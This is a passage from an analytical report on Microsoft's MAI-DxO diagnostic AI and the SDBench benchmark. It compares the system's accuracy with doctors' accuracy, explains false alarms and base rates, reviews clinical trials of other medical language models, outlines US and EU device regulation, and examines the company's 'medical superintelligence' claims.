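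SDBench doesn't let doctors refer a patient to a specialist. A primary care doctor who realised that the 63-year-old woman had a rare disease affecting several organs, and sent her to the right specialist the same day, would be practising good medicine. On the benchmark, that doctor has to guess the name of the disease and will probably be wrong. The 19.9% therefore measures how often a generalist can diagnose a very hard case alone, and is weak evidence of how often such a doctor's patients would go without a diagnosis.

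Each published case has a reference diagnosis because the patient's doctors, with help from pathologists and other specialists, eventually reached one, which is also evidence that teams can solve these cases. Those doctors had days or weeks and a real patient to examine, so their success can't be fairly compared with results from a 12-minute exercise. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* quotes Microsoft's description of these as "cases that expert physicians struggle to answer", but the study did not test expert physicians in the relevant fields.

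Three generalists working together would probably have done clearly better than one, but still worse than MAI-DxO. As a rough guide, if three open-book generalists worked on each case separately, each with a 36% chance of being right, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would name the right disease in 74% of cases (1 − 0.64³). Real doctors tend to miss the same rare diseases, which would lower that figure, and the group would still have to recognise the right answer among its three. But doctors who talk to each other may also think of questions that none would have asked alone.

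A group that included the right specialist could do much better than that, but nobody has tested one on SDBench. The experiment would need about as much of doctors' time as the preprint's test, which took its 21 doctors about 150 hours in total. Five specialists per case, chosen by field and given half an hour each, would take 140 hours for the 56 cases. Choosing specialists by field would give them a hint about the answer, so the researchers would have to base the choice on the opening of the case alone, as a referring doctor would.

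Comparing the system with generalists still makes sense for some purposes. Nori and colleagues mention clinicians in remote and poorly resourced places, where the realistic alternative to the software may be one generalist with no specialist nearby. The 47-point gap with an open-book generalist is the relevant comparison for patients there, but not for patients in a large teaching hospital, where the NEJM cases come from.

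### A chat window in place of a patient

The doctors could not see, hear or touch a patient. *Microsoft says its AI shows 'higher diagnostic accuracy' than doctors in tests*, citing Futurism, notes that another AI agent retrieved details from existing records, which limits how closely the exercise resembles a conversation between doctor and patient.

Microsoft's answer is that every player used the same Gatekeeper. Nori and colleagues deliberately treated it as an oracle about the patient and left bedside skills such as empathy to other researchers. But equal conditions can still suit one side better. Language models routinely work in text, while doctors normally observe the patient too. Often before deciding what to ask, a doctor notices that the patient looks grey, is guarding one side of the abdomen or hesitates over a question about alcohol. In SDBench, a doctor has to request such observations,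 and the Gatekeeper makes up any that are not in the file.

The text format matters less for some diseases than for others. In the Erdheim-Chester case, the decisive evidence was a biopsy and a genetic test, and seeing the patient would not have replaced either. In an emergency department, a doctor's first impression of how ill someone looks matters more, so the text format may put doctors at a greater disadvantage on the emergency cases.

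Earlier work on the same NEJM series suggests that the chat window is not the main reason for the doctors' low scores. McDuff and colleagues, whose AMIE research the first section mentioned, gave 20 clinicians 302 of these cases with the findings already set out and let them list up to ten possible diagnoses for each. Without help, their lists contained the right diagnosis only about a third of the time. SDBench's doctors had to find the facts themselves and commit to a single answer, so a closed-book score of around 20% is believable for generalists on cases this hard.

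### How much effort the doctors put in

The doctors in the preprint averaged less than 12 minutes per case, whereas a doctor with a difficult patient might think about the case overnight. Nori and colleagues set no limit on time or on the number of tests, so the doctors could have taken longer, but they were also asked to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, which encourages speed. The preprint reports no reward for correct answers, and a wrong diagnosis harmed nobody.

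The doctors do not seem to have been careless. They typed about 14 requests in an average case, which is a lot for 12 minutes. Nori and colleagues found that doctors who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, though with a lot of variation. This could be because some doctors gave up too early, but it fits equally well with better doctors recognising more possibilities and so having more to test for.

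The researchers could test whether lack of effort explains the doctors' low scores by paying a bonus for each correct diagnosis and giving each doctor ten cases over several weeks instead of 36. If accuracy stayed near 20%, lack of effort would no longer be a serious objection. Accuracy could plausibly rise by several points, but motivation alone is unlikely to raise a closed-book generalist from 20% to anywhere near 80%, because effort can't help a doctor recall a disease they never learned about.

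### How doctors have scored in other studies

Two other studies published in 2026 compared doctors with language models on hospital records, and in both the doctors came much closer.

In the study by Brodeur and colleagues described in the previous section, o1-preview scored 67% on the charts of 76 patients seen at a Boston emergency department, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives only the better doctor's 55%. The gap between that doctor and the model is about nine patients out of 76, small enough that chance could account for a good part of it.

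Ferber and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, simulated an emergency department with 574 cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records from Beth Israel Deaconess. The AI system, which used GPT-4o and o1-preview, worked through an electronic patient record by itself. The researchers compared it on 311 of the cases with ten doctors who specialized in internal medicine, radiology, or blood diseases and cancer. The doctors were right 78.1% of the time and the AI 87.8%.

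| Cases | Doctors | Doctors correct | AI correct | AI score ÷ doctors' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 56 NEJM cases | 21 generalists, closed-book | 19.9% | 83.9% | 4.2 |
| *Science* paper, NEJM cases | Generalists, closed-book | 22% | 83.2% | 3.8 |
| *Science* paper, NEJM cases | Generalists, open-book | 36.1% | 83.2% | 2.3 |
| *Science* paper, emergency cases | Generalists, open-book | 46.8% | 80.3% | 1.7 |
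| Brodeur and colleagues, 76 emergency patients | Two senior doctors | 50% and 55% | 67% | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Ferber and colleagues, 311 hospital cases | Ten hospital doctors | 78.1% | 87.8% | 1.1 |

The AI scores range from 67% to 88% and the doctors' scores from 20% to 78%, so nearly all the variation in the ratio comes from the doctors' scores. The AI scored higher in every row, including those where the doctors were working in or near their own field, but a reader who saw only the last row probably wouldn't call the result superhuman.

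Differences in the tasks explain much of the spread in scores. Ferber and colleagues' cases covered only eight diagnoses, whereas the answer in SDBench can be any disease. A doctor who sees the same few diseases repeatedly soon learns what to expect, and even a blind guess would be right one time in eight. With so few possible answers, an incomplete investigation is often enough. The doctors in the *Nature* study requested only 38.3% of the relevant procedures, compared with 53.5% for the AI, yet still reached 78.1% accuracy.

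The rules for a correct answer also differ. In a separate test on 143 NEJM cases, Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the right disease appeared in the model's differential diagnosis, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). MAI-DxO's first list for the 63-year-old woman contained IgG4-related disease, Erdheim-Chester disease and lymphoma. That list would have passed this kind of test before MAI-DxO ordered any investigations. On SDBench, submitting all three would probably have scored 3, which counts as wrong, because the marking scheme penalises unrelated additions to a correct diagnosis.

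The doctors' specialities also matter. Ferber and colleagues tested hospital doctors on inpatients. Seventeen of the 21 doctors in the preprint worked in primary care, where doctors rarely take an investigation as far as a biopsy. If Microsoft had used hospital doctors for the emergency cases and drawn the answers from a short list, its 46.8% would surely have been higher, though nobody can say whether it would have reached 78%.

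*EarlyDx*, a benchmark from July 2026, also uses admissions from MIMIC-IV. The task is to give the diagnoses that the evidence supports at the time of admission. On conditions that need urgent treatment, no AI system matched a clinician's balance of sensitivity (the share of patients with a condition who are identified) and precision (the share of diagnoses given that are correct).

Suppose that 10 of 100 patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A system that flags 30 patients and catches 9 of the 10 has a sensitivity of 90% but a precision of 30%. A doctor who flags 10 and catches 8 has 80% for both. The system misses one fewer patient with sepsis than the doctor but raises 21 false alarms instead of 2. SDBench cannot detect this kind of difference because it accepts one final diagnosis per patient and gives no credit or penalty for earlier warnings.

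The models in *EarlyDx* mostly picked out diagnoses that the record already named, and did far worse when they had to infer one. That result and MAI-DxO's 80.3% on emergency cases can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the tasks differ. MAI-DxO can order tests until a diagnosis becomes clear, while *EarlyDx* stops at admission. *EarlyDx* also counts a sensible suspicion as an error if the hospital later ruled it out, which penalises careful doctors and models.

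### Doctors who use AI

Neither Microsoft study included doctors working with a language model. In the preprint, the researchers excluded AI help to measure the doctors' own ability, which is a legitimate aim. But a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system would mostly want to know how well its doctors would do with it, and that can't be learned by comparing doctors with the system.

When McDuff and colleagues tested clinicians on NEJM cases, the clinicians listed the right diagnosis about 36% of the time unaided, 44% with search engines and other standard resources, and 52% with help from a Google language model. The model alone reached 59%, so the clinicians using it must sometimes have rejected or overlooked a correct suggestion.

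In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work on written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. They marked the doctors' reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it.

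A second trial from the same group gave a more encouraging result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, for example whether to start a treatment or order a further test. Those with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case than those with only conventional resources but scored 6.5 points higher, about the same as GPT-4 alone. Doctors may find it easier to use management advice that includes something they had forgotten than to give up a diagnosis they have already settled on.

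These trials used models that are now several generations old, and all of them gave the doctor the facts of the case instead of requiring the doctor to gather them. On SDBench, a model could help earlier, by suggesting which question to ask next. A doctor who would never have thought to ask about hand sanitizer could do so once the model suggested it. Such suggestions are easier for a doctor to use than a complete rival diagnosis, because asking a question takes almost no effort and the patient's reply shows whether it was useful.

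David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who was not involved in Brodeur and colleagues' study, drew a similar conclusion from its results. He told Michigan Public that the model was "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time", and that the open question was how to use it in clinical work in ways that improve care.

Microsoft could test part of this on SDBench. One group of open-book doctors would work as before, while another would see MAI-DxO's suggested question or test at each turn and decide whether to follow it. If the second group scored close to 83%, the system would be useful as an assistant to generalists. If it scored 50%, which the earlier trials make quite possible, most of the benefit would be lost when doctors decided whether to follow the suggestions.

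## What the results say about real patients

Every score so far, for both the doctors and MAI-DxO, comes from patients who turned out to be ill. Many people who see a doctor about a cough or a headache have nothing seriously wrong with them, and a system for ordinary use has to recognise that too. Microsoft has not published a test of MAI-DxO on such people and has no results yet from live care. Trials of other language models with real patients and clinicians give some idea of what to expect.

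### Why false alarms went unmeasured

Because none of the NEJM patients is healthy or has a harmless condition, Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives, meaning diagnoses of a disease in people who don't have it. The researchers also do not know whether the system's gains on hard cases extend to common complaints.

In the *Science* paper, MAI-DxO gave a wrong answer in about one in six NEJM cases. Those patients all had a disease that needed diagnosing, so further tests were justified whatever diagnosis the system gave. In a healthy person, a wrong answer can lead to unnecessary tests.

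The NEJM series also favours systems that suspect rare diseases. A woman of 63 with breathlessness, a dry cough and thirst most likely has something far more common than Erdheim-Chester disease, but in this series a system does well by looking past the common explanations. The team tuned its prompts on such cases. With a family doctor's patients, the same prompts could make the system suspect rare diseases too often, or the base model might adjust once it knew where the patient came from. Microsoft could easily test this by running ordinary complaints through the system twice, labelled once as journal cases and once as clinic visits.

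### How rarity changes the meaning of a diagnosis

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Of 1,000 patients at a clinic, 10 have a serious rare disease. A system names the disease in 90% of the patients who have it and in 5% of those who don't. It therefore finds 9 of the 10 and raises about 50 false alarms among the other 990. The chance that a patient with an alarm really has the disease follows from Bayes' rule:

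P(disease | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

So about 85% of the alarms are wrong, although the system is right about more than nine patients in ten. The result depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested (the base rate):

| Patients with the disease, per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
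| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 50 | 2% |

A hospital conference on difficult cases resembles the top row of the table, and a walk-in clinic is closer to the bottom two. Doctors could trust a system at the conference and ignore it at the clinic, even if its two percentages were the same in both places.

If 10 of every 1,000 patients are sick, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would detect one more sick patient. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would remove about 45 false alarms, and nearly two in three of the remaining alarms would be correct. SDBench measures something close to the detection rate but does not estimate the false-alarm rate, which in this example has a greater effect on how useful an alarm is.

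Whether fifty false alarms are too many depends on the follow-up test. If a cheap blood test can settle each alarm, a clinic might gladly do 59 tests to find nine people with a serious disease. If each alarm leads to a needle biopsy beside the kidney, some healthy patients will bleed. Doctors raise false alarms too, but those in Microsoft's study also saw only sick patients, so the study doesn't show whether they would raise more or fewer than MAI-DxO.

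Tests also produce false alarms. Laboratories commonly set the normal range of a blood test so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. A standard American blood panel has 14 measurements. If they varied independently, about half of healthy people would have at least one abnormal value (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). The real share is lower because some measurements rise and fall together. Still, any doctor who orders many tests has to know which abnormal results to ignore.

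If Microsoft added healthy patients to SDBench, it would also have to change the Gatekeeper to fully capture this problem. The Gatekeeper would usually make up normal results for a healthy patient. It would have to invent misleading abnormalities about as often as real laboratories find them, or the simulated patients would be too easy to identify as healthy.

Accuracy alone would be a poor measure for this new set of patients, because a system that told all 1,000 people they were fine would be right 99% of the time and miss every serious case. A real model could make a similar mistake, since a common, harmless explanation is usually correct and a model that stops there will usually score well. Rao and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026) describe language models that settle on a diagnosis too early. MAI-DxO's Dr. Challenger role is meant to prevent this, though more suspicion can also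 lead to more false alarms. A useful test would report separately how many serious diseases the system missed and how many it wrongly suspected.

### How far the emergency cases help

The 325 emergency cases are closer to ordinary medicine than the NEJM series, and MAI-DxO's score of 80.3% on them is the best published evidence that it can do more than solve puzzles. But the hospital had admitted all of these patients, so someone had already made one of the most important decisions in an emergency department, which is whether a person with chest pain, for example, needs a bed or can go home.

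About 64 of the system's 325 answers were wrong, and the published score counts them all equally. But mistaking a heart attack for indigestion is a very different error from the reverse. Microsoft could sort the errors into missed diseases, wrongly suspected diseases and answers that were just too vague. That would give a first, partial look at false alarms without any new cases.

The team could also run a better check by building a further set of cases from visits that ended with the patient going home, which the source database covers. The reference diagnoses would be unreliable, since a hospital often learns nothing more about a patient after discharge, but researchers could at least look for people who returned within a month with something worse. The set would also need to be fairly large, because even if MAI-DxO raised no false alarms in 300 discharged patients, the true false-alarm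 rate could still be about 1%.

The records made MAI-DxO's task easier than diagnosing the patient at the original visit, because a nurse or doctor had already listened to the patient and written down what seemed important. IBTimes UK makes this point about both sets of cases, noting that the records came from people's earlier clinical work. MAI-DxO chose which facts to request, but it did not have to get them by talking with the patient.

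### What a written simulation leaves out

The Gatekeeper replies in clinical language, and Nori and colleagues compare questioning it to reviewing a medical record. Patients are harder to question. Someone who reports dizziness may mean that the room spins or that they nearly fainted, which point to different diseases. A frightened person may play down chest pain, and a confused one may give two different answers to the same question. MAI-DxO's ability to choose useful questions is little evidence that it would notice when a patient's answer is unclear or unreliable.

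Physical examination is missing too. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a simulation of 120 video consultations, in which ten doctors acted as patients across 20 scenarios. Experienced doctors did better than Google's system, especially at identifying warning signs and conducting the examination. The system did correct one patient's inhaler technique and guide others through movements to check a shoulder, so video may allow some parts of an examination that text doesn't, though not feeling whether an abdomen is rigid.

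MAI-DxO also reads no images in the benchmark. When it orders a scan, it receives a written description, so a radiologist has already interpreted the image. Yet Mediafax quotes a social media post in which Suleyman, discussing the *Science* paper, claims to outperform humans at diagnosing very rare conditions from records, radiology and pathology images. The study supports this claim for written records but did not test diagnosis from images.

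Every test in SDBench happens as soon as the player orders it. A real patient may refuse a biopsy, so the doctor needs a second-best plan, or may get worse while waiting for a result. Making one request at a time lowered MAI-DxO's costs in the preprint, but it would also slow down the investigation of a real patient. When a patient might have sepsis, a doctor orders several tests at once and starts antibiotics before the results are back, because ordering tests one at a time to save money could take too long.

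SDBench stops once the player names a disease, so the player never treats the patient. Doctors often treat first and use the response to help make the diagnosis, for example when an inhaler relieves a wheeze. Libnanews notes that the protocol does not cover the safety of treatment or what happens to the patient afterwards. A correct diagnosis helps the patient only if it leads to better treatment or prevents worse treatment.

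### A Google system with patients in Boston

The closest evidence from live care concerns AMIE, Google's diagnostic system. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 patients who chatted with AMIE before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic. Researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess published the study in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Peter Brodeur also led the April 2026 *Science* study of o1-preview.

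The procedure ran as follows:

1. Clinic staff ruled out anyone who needed emergency care.
2. Up to five days before the appointment, the patient typed answers to AMIE's questions from home, and AMIE offered some possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.
3. A doctor watched the whole chat by screen sharing and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in danger or distress.
4. The clinician who was due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary, then held the appointment as usual.
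5. Eight weeks later, three internists read the patient's chart and decided what the final diagnosis had been.

The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but with about 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. In a service with thousands of users, that would mean many dangerous conversations. The chats also contained errors. The preprint lists three times when a supervisor stepped in with a remark to the patient, once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the journal version, reports one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and five cases that needed clinical clarification.

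AMIE's first-choice diagnosis matched the final one for 55 (56%) of the 98 patients who also attended their appointments. The final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions for 73 patients and among its first seven for 88 (90%). The 56% is the nearest equivalent to an SDBench score, because SDBench accepts a single answer. It is much lower than MAI-DxO's 80.3% on the emergency cases, but AMIE could not order tests, see the medical record or examine anyone. The gap therefore shows how much uncertainty can remain after an interview alone, not that MAI-DxO is the better system.

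Of the 98 patients, 52 got their final diagnosis without any confirming test. Many urgent complaints go away by themselves, and a doctor may reasonably name the most likely cause and wait. SDBench has no option to wait, so it can't measure whether MAI-DxO would recommend waiting when that is appropriate.

These 52 cases also weaken the accuracy figure. The reference diagnosis was the doctor's judgment, and the doctor had usually received AMIE's list before the visit. If AMIE listed a muscle strain and the doctor then wrote "muscle strain" in the chart, that counted as a match, even though AMIE may have influenced the doctor. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in this group, but that could equally be because the diseases were easier to diagnose, and AMIE was still fairly accurate in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

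A panel of internists then compared AMIE's work with the clinicians', without knowing whose was whose. They found no significant difference in the quality of the lists of possible diagnoses or the safety of the care plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of seeing the patient, the record and AMIE's suggestions, so their opinions were not independent of AMIE's. The result on cost still raises doubt about whether MAI-DxO's simulated savings would carry over to a clinic. AMIE is a different system and lacks MAI-DxO's prompts to consider cost, but the result suggests that judging what is worth doing for a particular patient is a separate skill from finding the diagnosis.

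The participants were not typical of the clinic's patients. The clinic had 1,452 urgent appointments during the study period, but only 100 people finished a chat. Participants had to use a computer instead of a phone, have English as their main language and raise a single complaint unrelated to mental health. People over 60 made over half of the clinic's urgent visits, but about half of the participants were under 50. Older patients tend to have several illnesses at once, which makes diagnosis harder. Even in this selected group, two people had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss a problem that was not the one in their appointment record and that the study excluded. This mismatch cannot arise in a case file that starts with the correct complaint.

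According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, clinicians returned questionnaires for 60 of the visits and had read AMIE's report before 44 of them. They found that the report helped them prepare for 33 of those 44. One clinician thought AMIE had done some harm by listing lymphoma as a possibility, because this may have made the patient anxious. A list of seven diseases is more likely than a list of three to include the right one, but also to include a cancer the patient doesn't have.

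The study shows that a supervised chat of this kind is feasible and acceptable to patients who volunteer for it. Because it had no comparison group of patients who saw their doctor without AMIE, it cannot show that AMIE improved anyone's health.

### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

A much larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), tested an AI tool that OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built into the clinics' electronic records. The tool ran in the background during visits and alerted clinicians when their notes or plan seemed to contain a mistake, but the clinicians stayed in charge.

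The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if 100 visits without the tool contained 25 diagnostic errors, 100 visits with it would contain about 21.

This is better evidence of practical benefit than any SDBench score, because the patients were ordinary and many had minor infections. One reason for the benefit may be that an alert, like a suggested question, is easier to act on than a rival diagnosis. But the doctors who rated the visits relied on written notes, which the tool may have improved more than the care. The study found no significant difference in how many patients said they felt better afterwards. OpenAI also helped evaluate its own model, as Microsoft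 and Google did with theirs.

The Kenyan result supports the general idea that language models can help in routine care, but it provides little evidence about MAI-DxO. The Kenyan tool commented on a clinician's plan, so it could rely on the clinician's judgment of which patients were well. MAI-DxO would have to make that judgment itself, because it starts from the complaint and leads the investigation.

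### Patients who consult a chatbot by themselves

A patient who uses a model without a clinician has to decide what to mention and what to do with the answer. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested this with 1,298 members of the British public. Each received a written medical scenario and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of help to seek, such as a family doctor or an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

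Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and did no better than the control group at this or at choosing where to go for care. Some left out important details when describing the problem, and some did not adopt a correct suggestion. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o, and participants who were not ill. A newer model that asks more questions may well do better. Still, the 60-point gap between a model alone and a model with its user is larger than any gain that MAI-DxO's panel produced.

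MAI-DxO has one relevant advantage, since it asks for the information it needs instead of relying on the user to volunteer it. But this only helps if the user can answer, and a patient may not understand medical terms that the Gatekeeper can handle, such as "hematocrit".

The public is already using health chatbots, well before such evidence is available. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI product that about 40 million people a day were using for health questions within weeks of its release. The researchers found problems with its advice on how urgently to seek care and with its safeguards for people at risk of suicide. Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School and was not involved in the research, said that language models are least safe "at the clinical extremes, where judgment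 separates missed emergencies from needless alarm". Missed emergencies and needless alarm are the two errors in the worked example above.

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to one such study, of ChatGPT Health, saying that people normally answer follow-up questions and that the product is not designed to give a single response to a scenario (Advisory Board, 2026). The objection is reasonable, and it is close to Microsoft's case for sequential diagnosis. But follow-up questions help only if people answer them well, so settling the matter requires testing the product with people.

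### The planned study of MAI-DxO

According to Inc. Russia, patients in the planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess will go through their normal care, from triage to tests, treatment and discharge. Those who consent will receive recommendations from MAI-DxO in parallel, and researchers will compare these with the doctors' decisions. The study is meant to cover several hospital settings.

This would fill several of the gaps described above. Patients would describe their own symptoms, test results would come from real tests instead of a program, and some patients would presumably have nothing serious. Because usual care continues, a bad recommendation should do limited harm.

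Neither Inc. Russia nor Libnanews gives the number of patients, the main outcome or a registration number. Registering the study publicly, as the AMIE team did on ClinicalTrials.gov, would make it harder for the researchers to switch to a more flattering outcome later. It is also unclear which base model the study will use and who will decide the correct diagnosis when MAI-DxO and the doctors disagree.

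The results could be much less useful if patients see MAI-DxO's recommendations during their care. Patients may repeat the recommendations to their doctors, who may then order a test they would otherwise have skipped, so the doctors' decisions would no longer be independent of the system. Sealing the recommendations until the patient goes home would solve this, but the study would then not show whether doctors make good use of them. The researchers could do the sealed comparison first and then run a randomised trial of the system as an aid to doctors.

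In a parallel design, MAI-DxO may ask for a scan that the doctors did not order. The researchers must then either scan the patient just for the study or leave the system without a result. They can therefore compare initial suspicions and proposed next steps quite well, but would struggle to score a complete investigation that departs from what the doctors did.

A study needs many patients to measure how often a system raises false alarms or misses diseases. If 1% of participants have a serious rare disease, as in the illustration above, a study the size of AMIE's would include about one of them, and a study would need about 1,000 patients to expect ten. Fewer patients might be enough in a hospital, where serious illness is more common than in a walk-in clinic, but the results would then be less applicable to clinics.

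The AMIE team began recruiting for its study in April 2025 and released its preprint eleven months later, in March 2026. If the MAI-DxO study starts around the end of 2026 and takes as long, its first results would appear late in 2027, probably too late to inform the deployments that Suleyman expects that year.

The choice of hospital also limits the conclusions. The emergency cases, the patients in the AMIE study and the emergency patients in the April 2026 study all came from Beth Israel Deaconess, a teaching hospital with experienced research staff and specialists close at hand. Success there would not show that the system works in a rural clinic.

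### What regulators would ask for

When Microsoft announced MAI-DxO, it promised "rigorous safety testing, clinical validation, and regulatory reviews" (Fortune, 2025). The scope of a regulatory review would depend mainly on what Microsoft says the product is for and who should use it.

In the United States, software intended to diagnose disease is generally a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation without relying primarily on the software. A version of MAI-DxO for patients would not qualify. A text-only version for doctors might, since it can list the findings for and against each disease. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 is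 more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. Software for emergency use would be harder to exempt, because a doctor with minutes to act may have no time to check the reasoning.

Without the exemption, Microsoft would need FDA authorisation to sell the system for diagnosis. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, and high-risk devices need full premarket approval. In either case, the FDA would want to know how the system performs on the kind of patients it is meant for. A general diagnostic tool would also be used on healthy patients, so the false-alarm rate, which Microsoft has not measured, would be one of the first figures FDA reviewers looked for.

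The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, the lower of the two middle risk classes. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A system that might miss sepsis or cancer is very unlikely to stay in class IIa. For all three classes, an independent body must assess the product before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence for the intended use. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight and record-keeping, but these did not yet apply to medical devices in November 2026.

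Microsoft advertises that hospitals can swap the base model for a better one. This fits poorly with both systems of rules, because regulators assess a particular product, and the panel's benefit differed greatly between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. American law lets a manufacturer agree with the FDA in advance on certain future changes and the tests each new version must pass. Microsoft could propose testing every new model on the same set of cases, including some healthy patients. It would have to keep those cases private, or the answers might end up in later models' training data.

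## What Microsoft means by medical superintelligence

Microsoft uses "medical superintelligence" for a system that does not exist yet, and it presents MAI-DxO as a step towards it. Since June 2025, the company has described medical superintelligence in several ways, with standards ranging from matching the skill of a human expert to outperforming the best health systems in the world.

### How the meaning has changed

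King and Nori put the phrase in the title of their June 2025 post but never defined it in the text. They came closest when they wrote that AI can blend breadth and depth of expertise, and so exceed "any individual physician" in many aspects of clinical reasoning. That claim compares AI with one doctor at a time and covers only clinical reasoning.

Suleyman went further in an interview that summer. Antera News' *Microsoft's AI Health Research Nears 'Medical Superintelligence' Breakthrough* (2025), apparently a repost of another outlet's article, quotes him describing a model "multiple times better than the best humans in the world", with the breadth of most expert clinicians and the depth of any one of them.

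If "better" means more accurate, no system can meet this standard where the best doctors are already right more than half the time, because it can't be right twice as often as they are. The hospital doctors in Ferber and colleagues' study scored 78.1%, so even a perfect system would have been only 1.28 times as accurate. Comparing error rates makes more sense. The AI in that study was wrong in 12.2% of cases and the doctors in 21.9%, so it made a little over half as many mistakes.

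By November 2025 the standard had dropped. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) predicted "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics", along with planning and prediction in working clinics. A version of the essay on interest.co.nz also describes "expert-level diagnostics". Such a system would only equal the best humans. In the same month, Reuters reported in *Microsoft launches ‘superintelligence’ team targeting medical diagnosis to start* that Suleyman wanted AI vastly more capable than humans in certain fields, starting with medical diagnosis.

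Suleyman's essay also gives the doctors' average score on the NEJM cases as their maximum, saying that human doctors "max out at about 20%". The best of the 21 doctors in the preprint scored 41%. This error matters because a claim of superintelligence depends on how the best people perform.

The October 2026 definition is the broadest. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft now defines medical superintelligence as the ability to surpass the best human-led health systems in medical reasoning and in coordinating a patient's care from start to finish. DonanımHaber gives a similar account but adds the best human experts as a comparison. Punto Informatico also reports that Microsoft wants to move beyond contests on single tasks, such as answering exam questions or producing diagnoses, but the study Microsoft published that day is such a contest.

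| Standard | What would test it | What Microsoft has published |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons better than any individual doctor | The same cases given to leading diagnosticians in each field | A comparison with generalists |
| Several times better than the best humans | The same comparison, with errors counted | No comparison with the best doctors |
| Expert level across all of diagnosis | Common and rare complaints, including healthy people, with specialists for comparison | Scores on hard published cases and on patients admitted from an emergency department |
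| Better than the best health systems throughout a patient's care | Patients' health over months or years, compared with results at a leading hospital | Nothing yet |

### Bostrom's definition and the example of chess

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest. MAI-DxO falls far short of that definition, and Microsoft does not claim otherwise. Suleyman's general definition is similar. He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches people at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond them.

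Bostrom also allowed for superintelligence in a single field, as long as the writer states the restriction. His example was an engineering superintelligence, which would vastly outperform the best human minds at engineering. "Medical superintelligence" is therefore a legitimate phrase, but a system would still have to beat the best doctors by a wide margin to qualify.

Chess programs meet both conditions in their own field. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no human can now compete with the strongest programs. The claim to superhuman play was easy to settle because Deep Blue played whole games against the best player alive, and the rules determined the winner. MAI-DxO competed with generalists at diagnosis, which is one part of a doctor's job, and a language model graded the answers.

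Medicine is also much less self-contained than chess. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) uses "domain-specific superintelligence" for systems with superhuman depth in a bounded field. Because one clinical decision may involve hormones, kidneys, the heart, drugs, scans, insurance rules and the patient's behaviour, the paper proposes many specialised systems working together. If medicine is a collection of fields, one average score can hide weakness in some of them.

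Other groups have also used strong language about AI diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the preprint of the Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess study, claimed superhuman performance in diagnosis and in decisions about treatment, and called for trials with patients. "Superhuman" there meant better than the doctors in the experiments, whereas in chess it means better than every human player.

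### The argument from the benchmark to the claim

Microsoft has not set out its case as a formal argument, but its statements fit together like this:

1. MAI-DxO diagnoses hard cases more accurately than generalists.
2. It joins a generalist's breadth to a specialist's depth, so it can exceed any individual doctor.
3. Orchestration and better base models will extend this lead across medicine.
4. Medical superintelligence is therefore near.

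The *Science* paper supports the first premise, at least for simulated cases.

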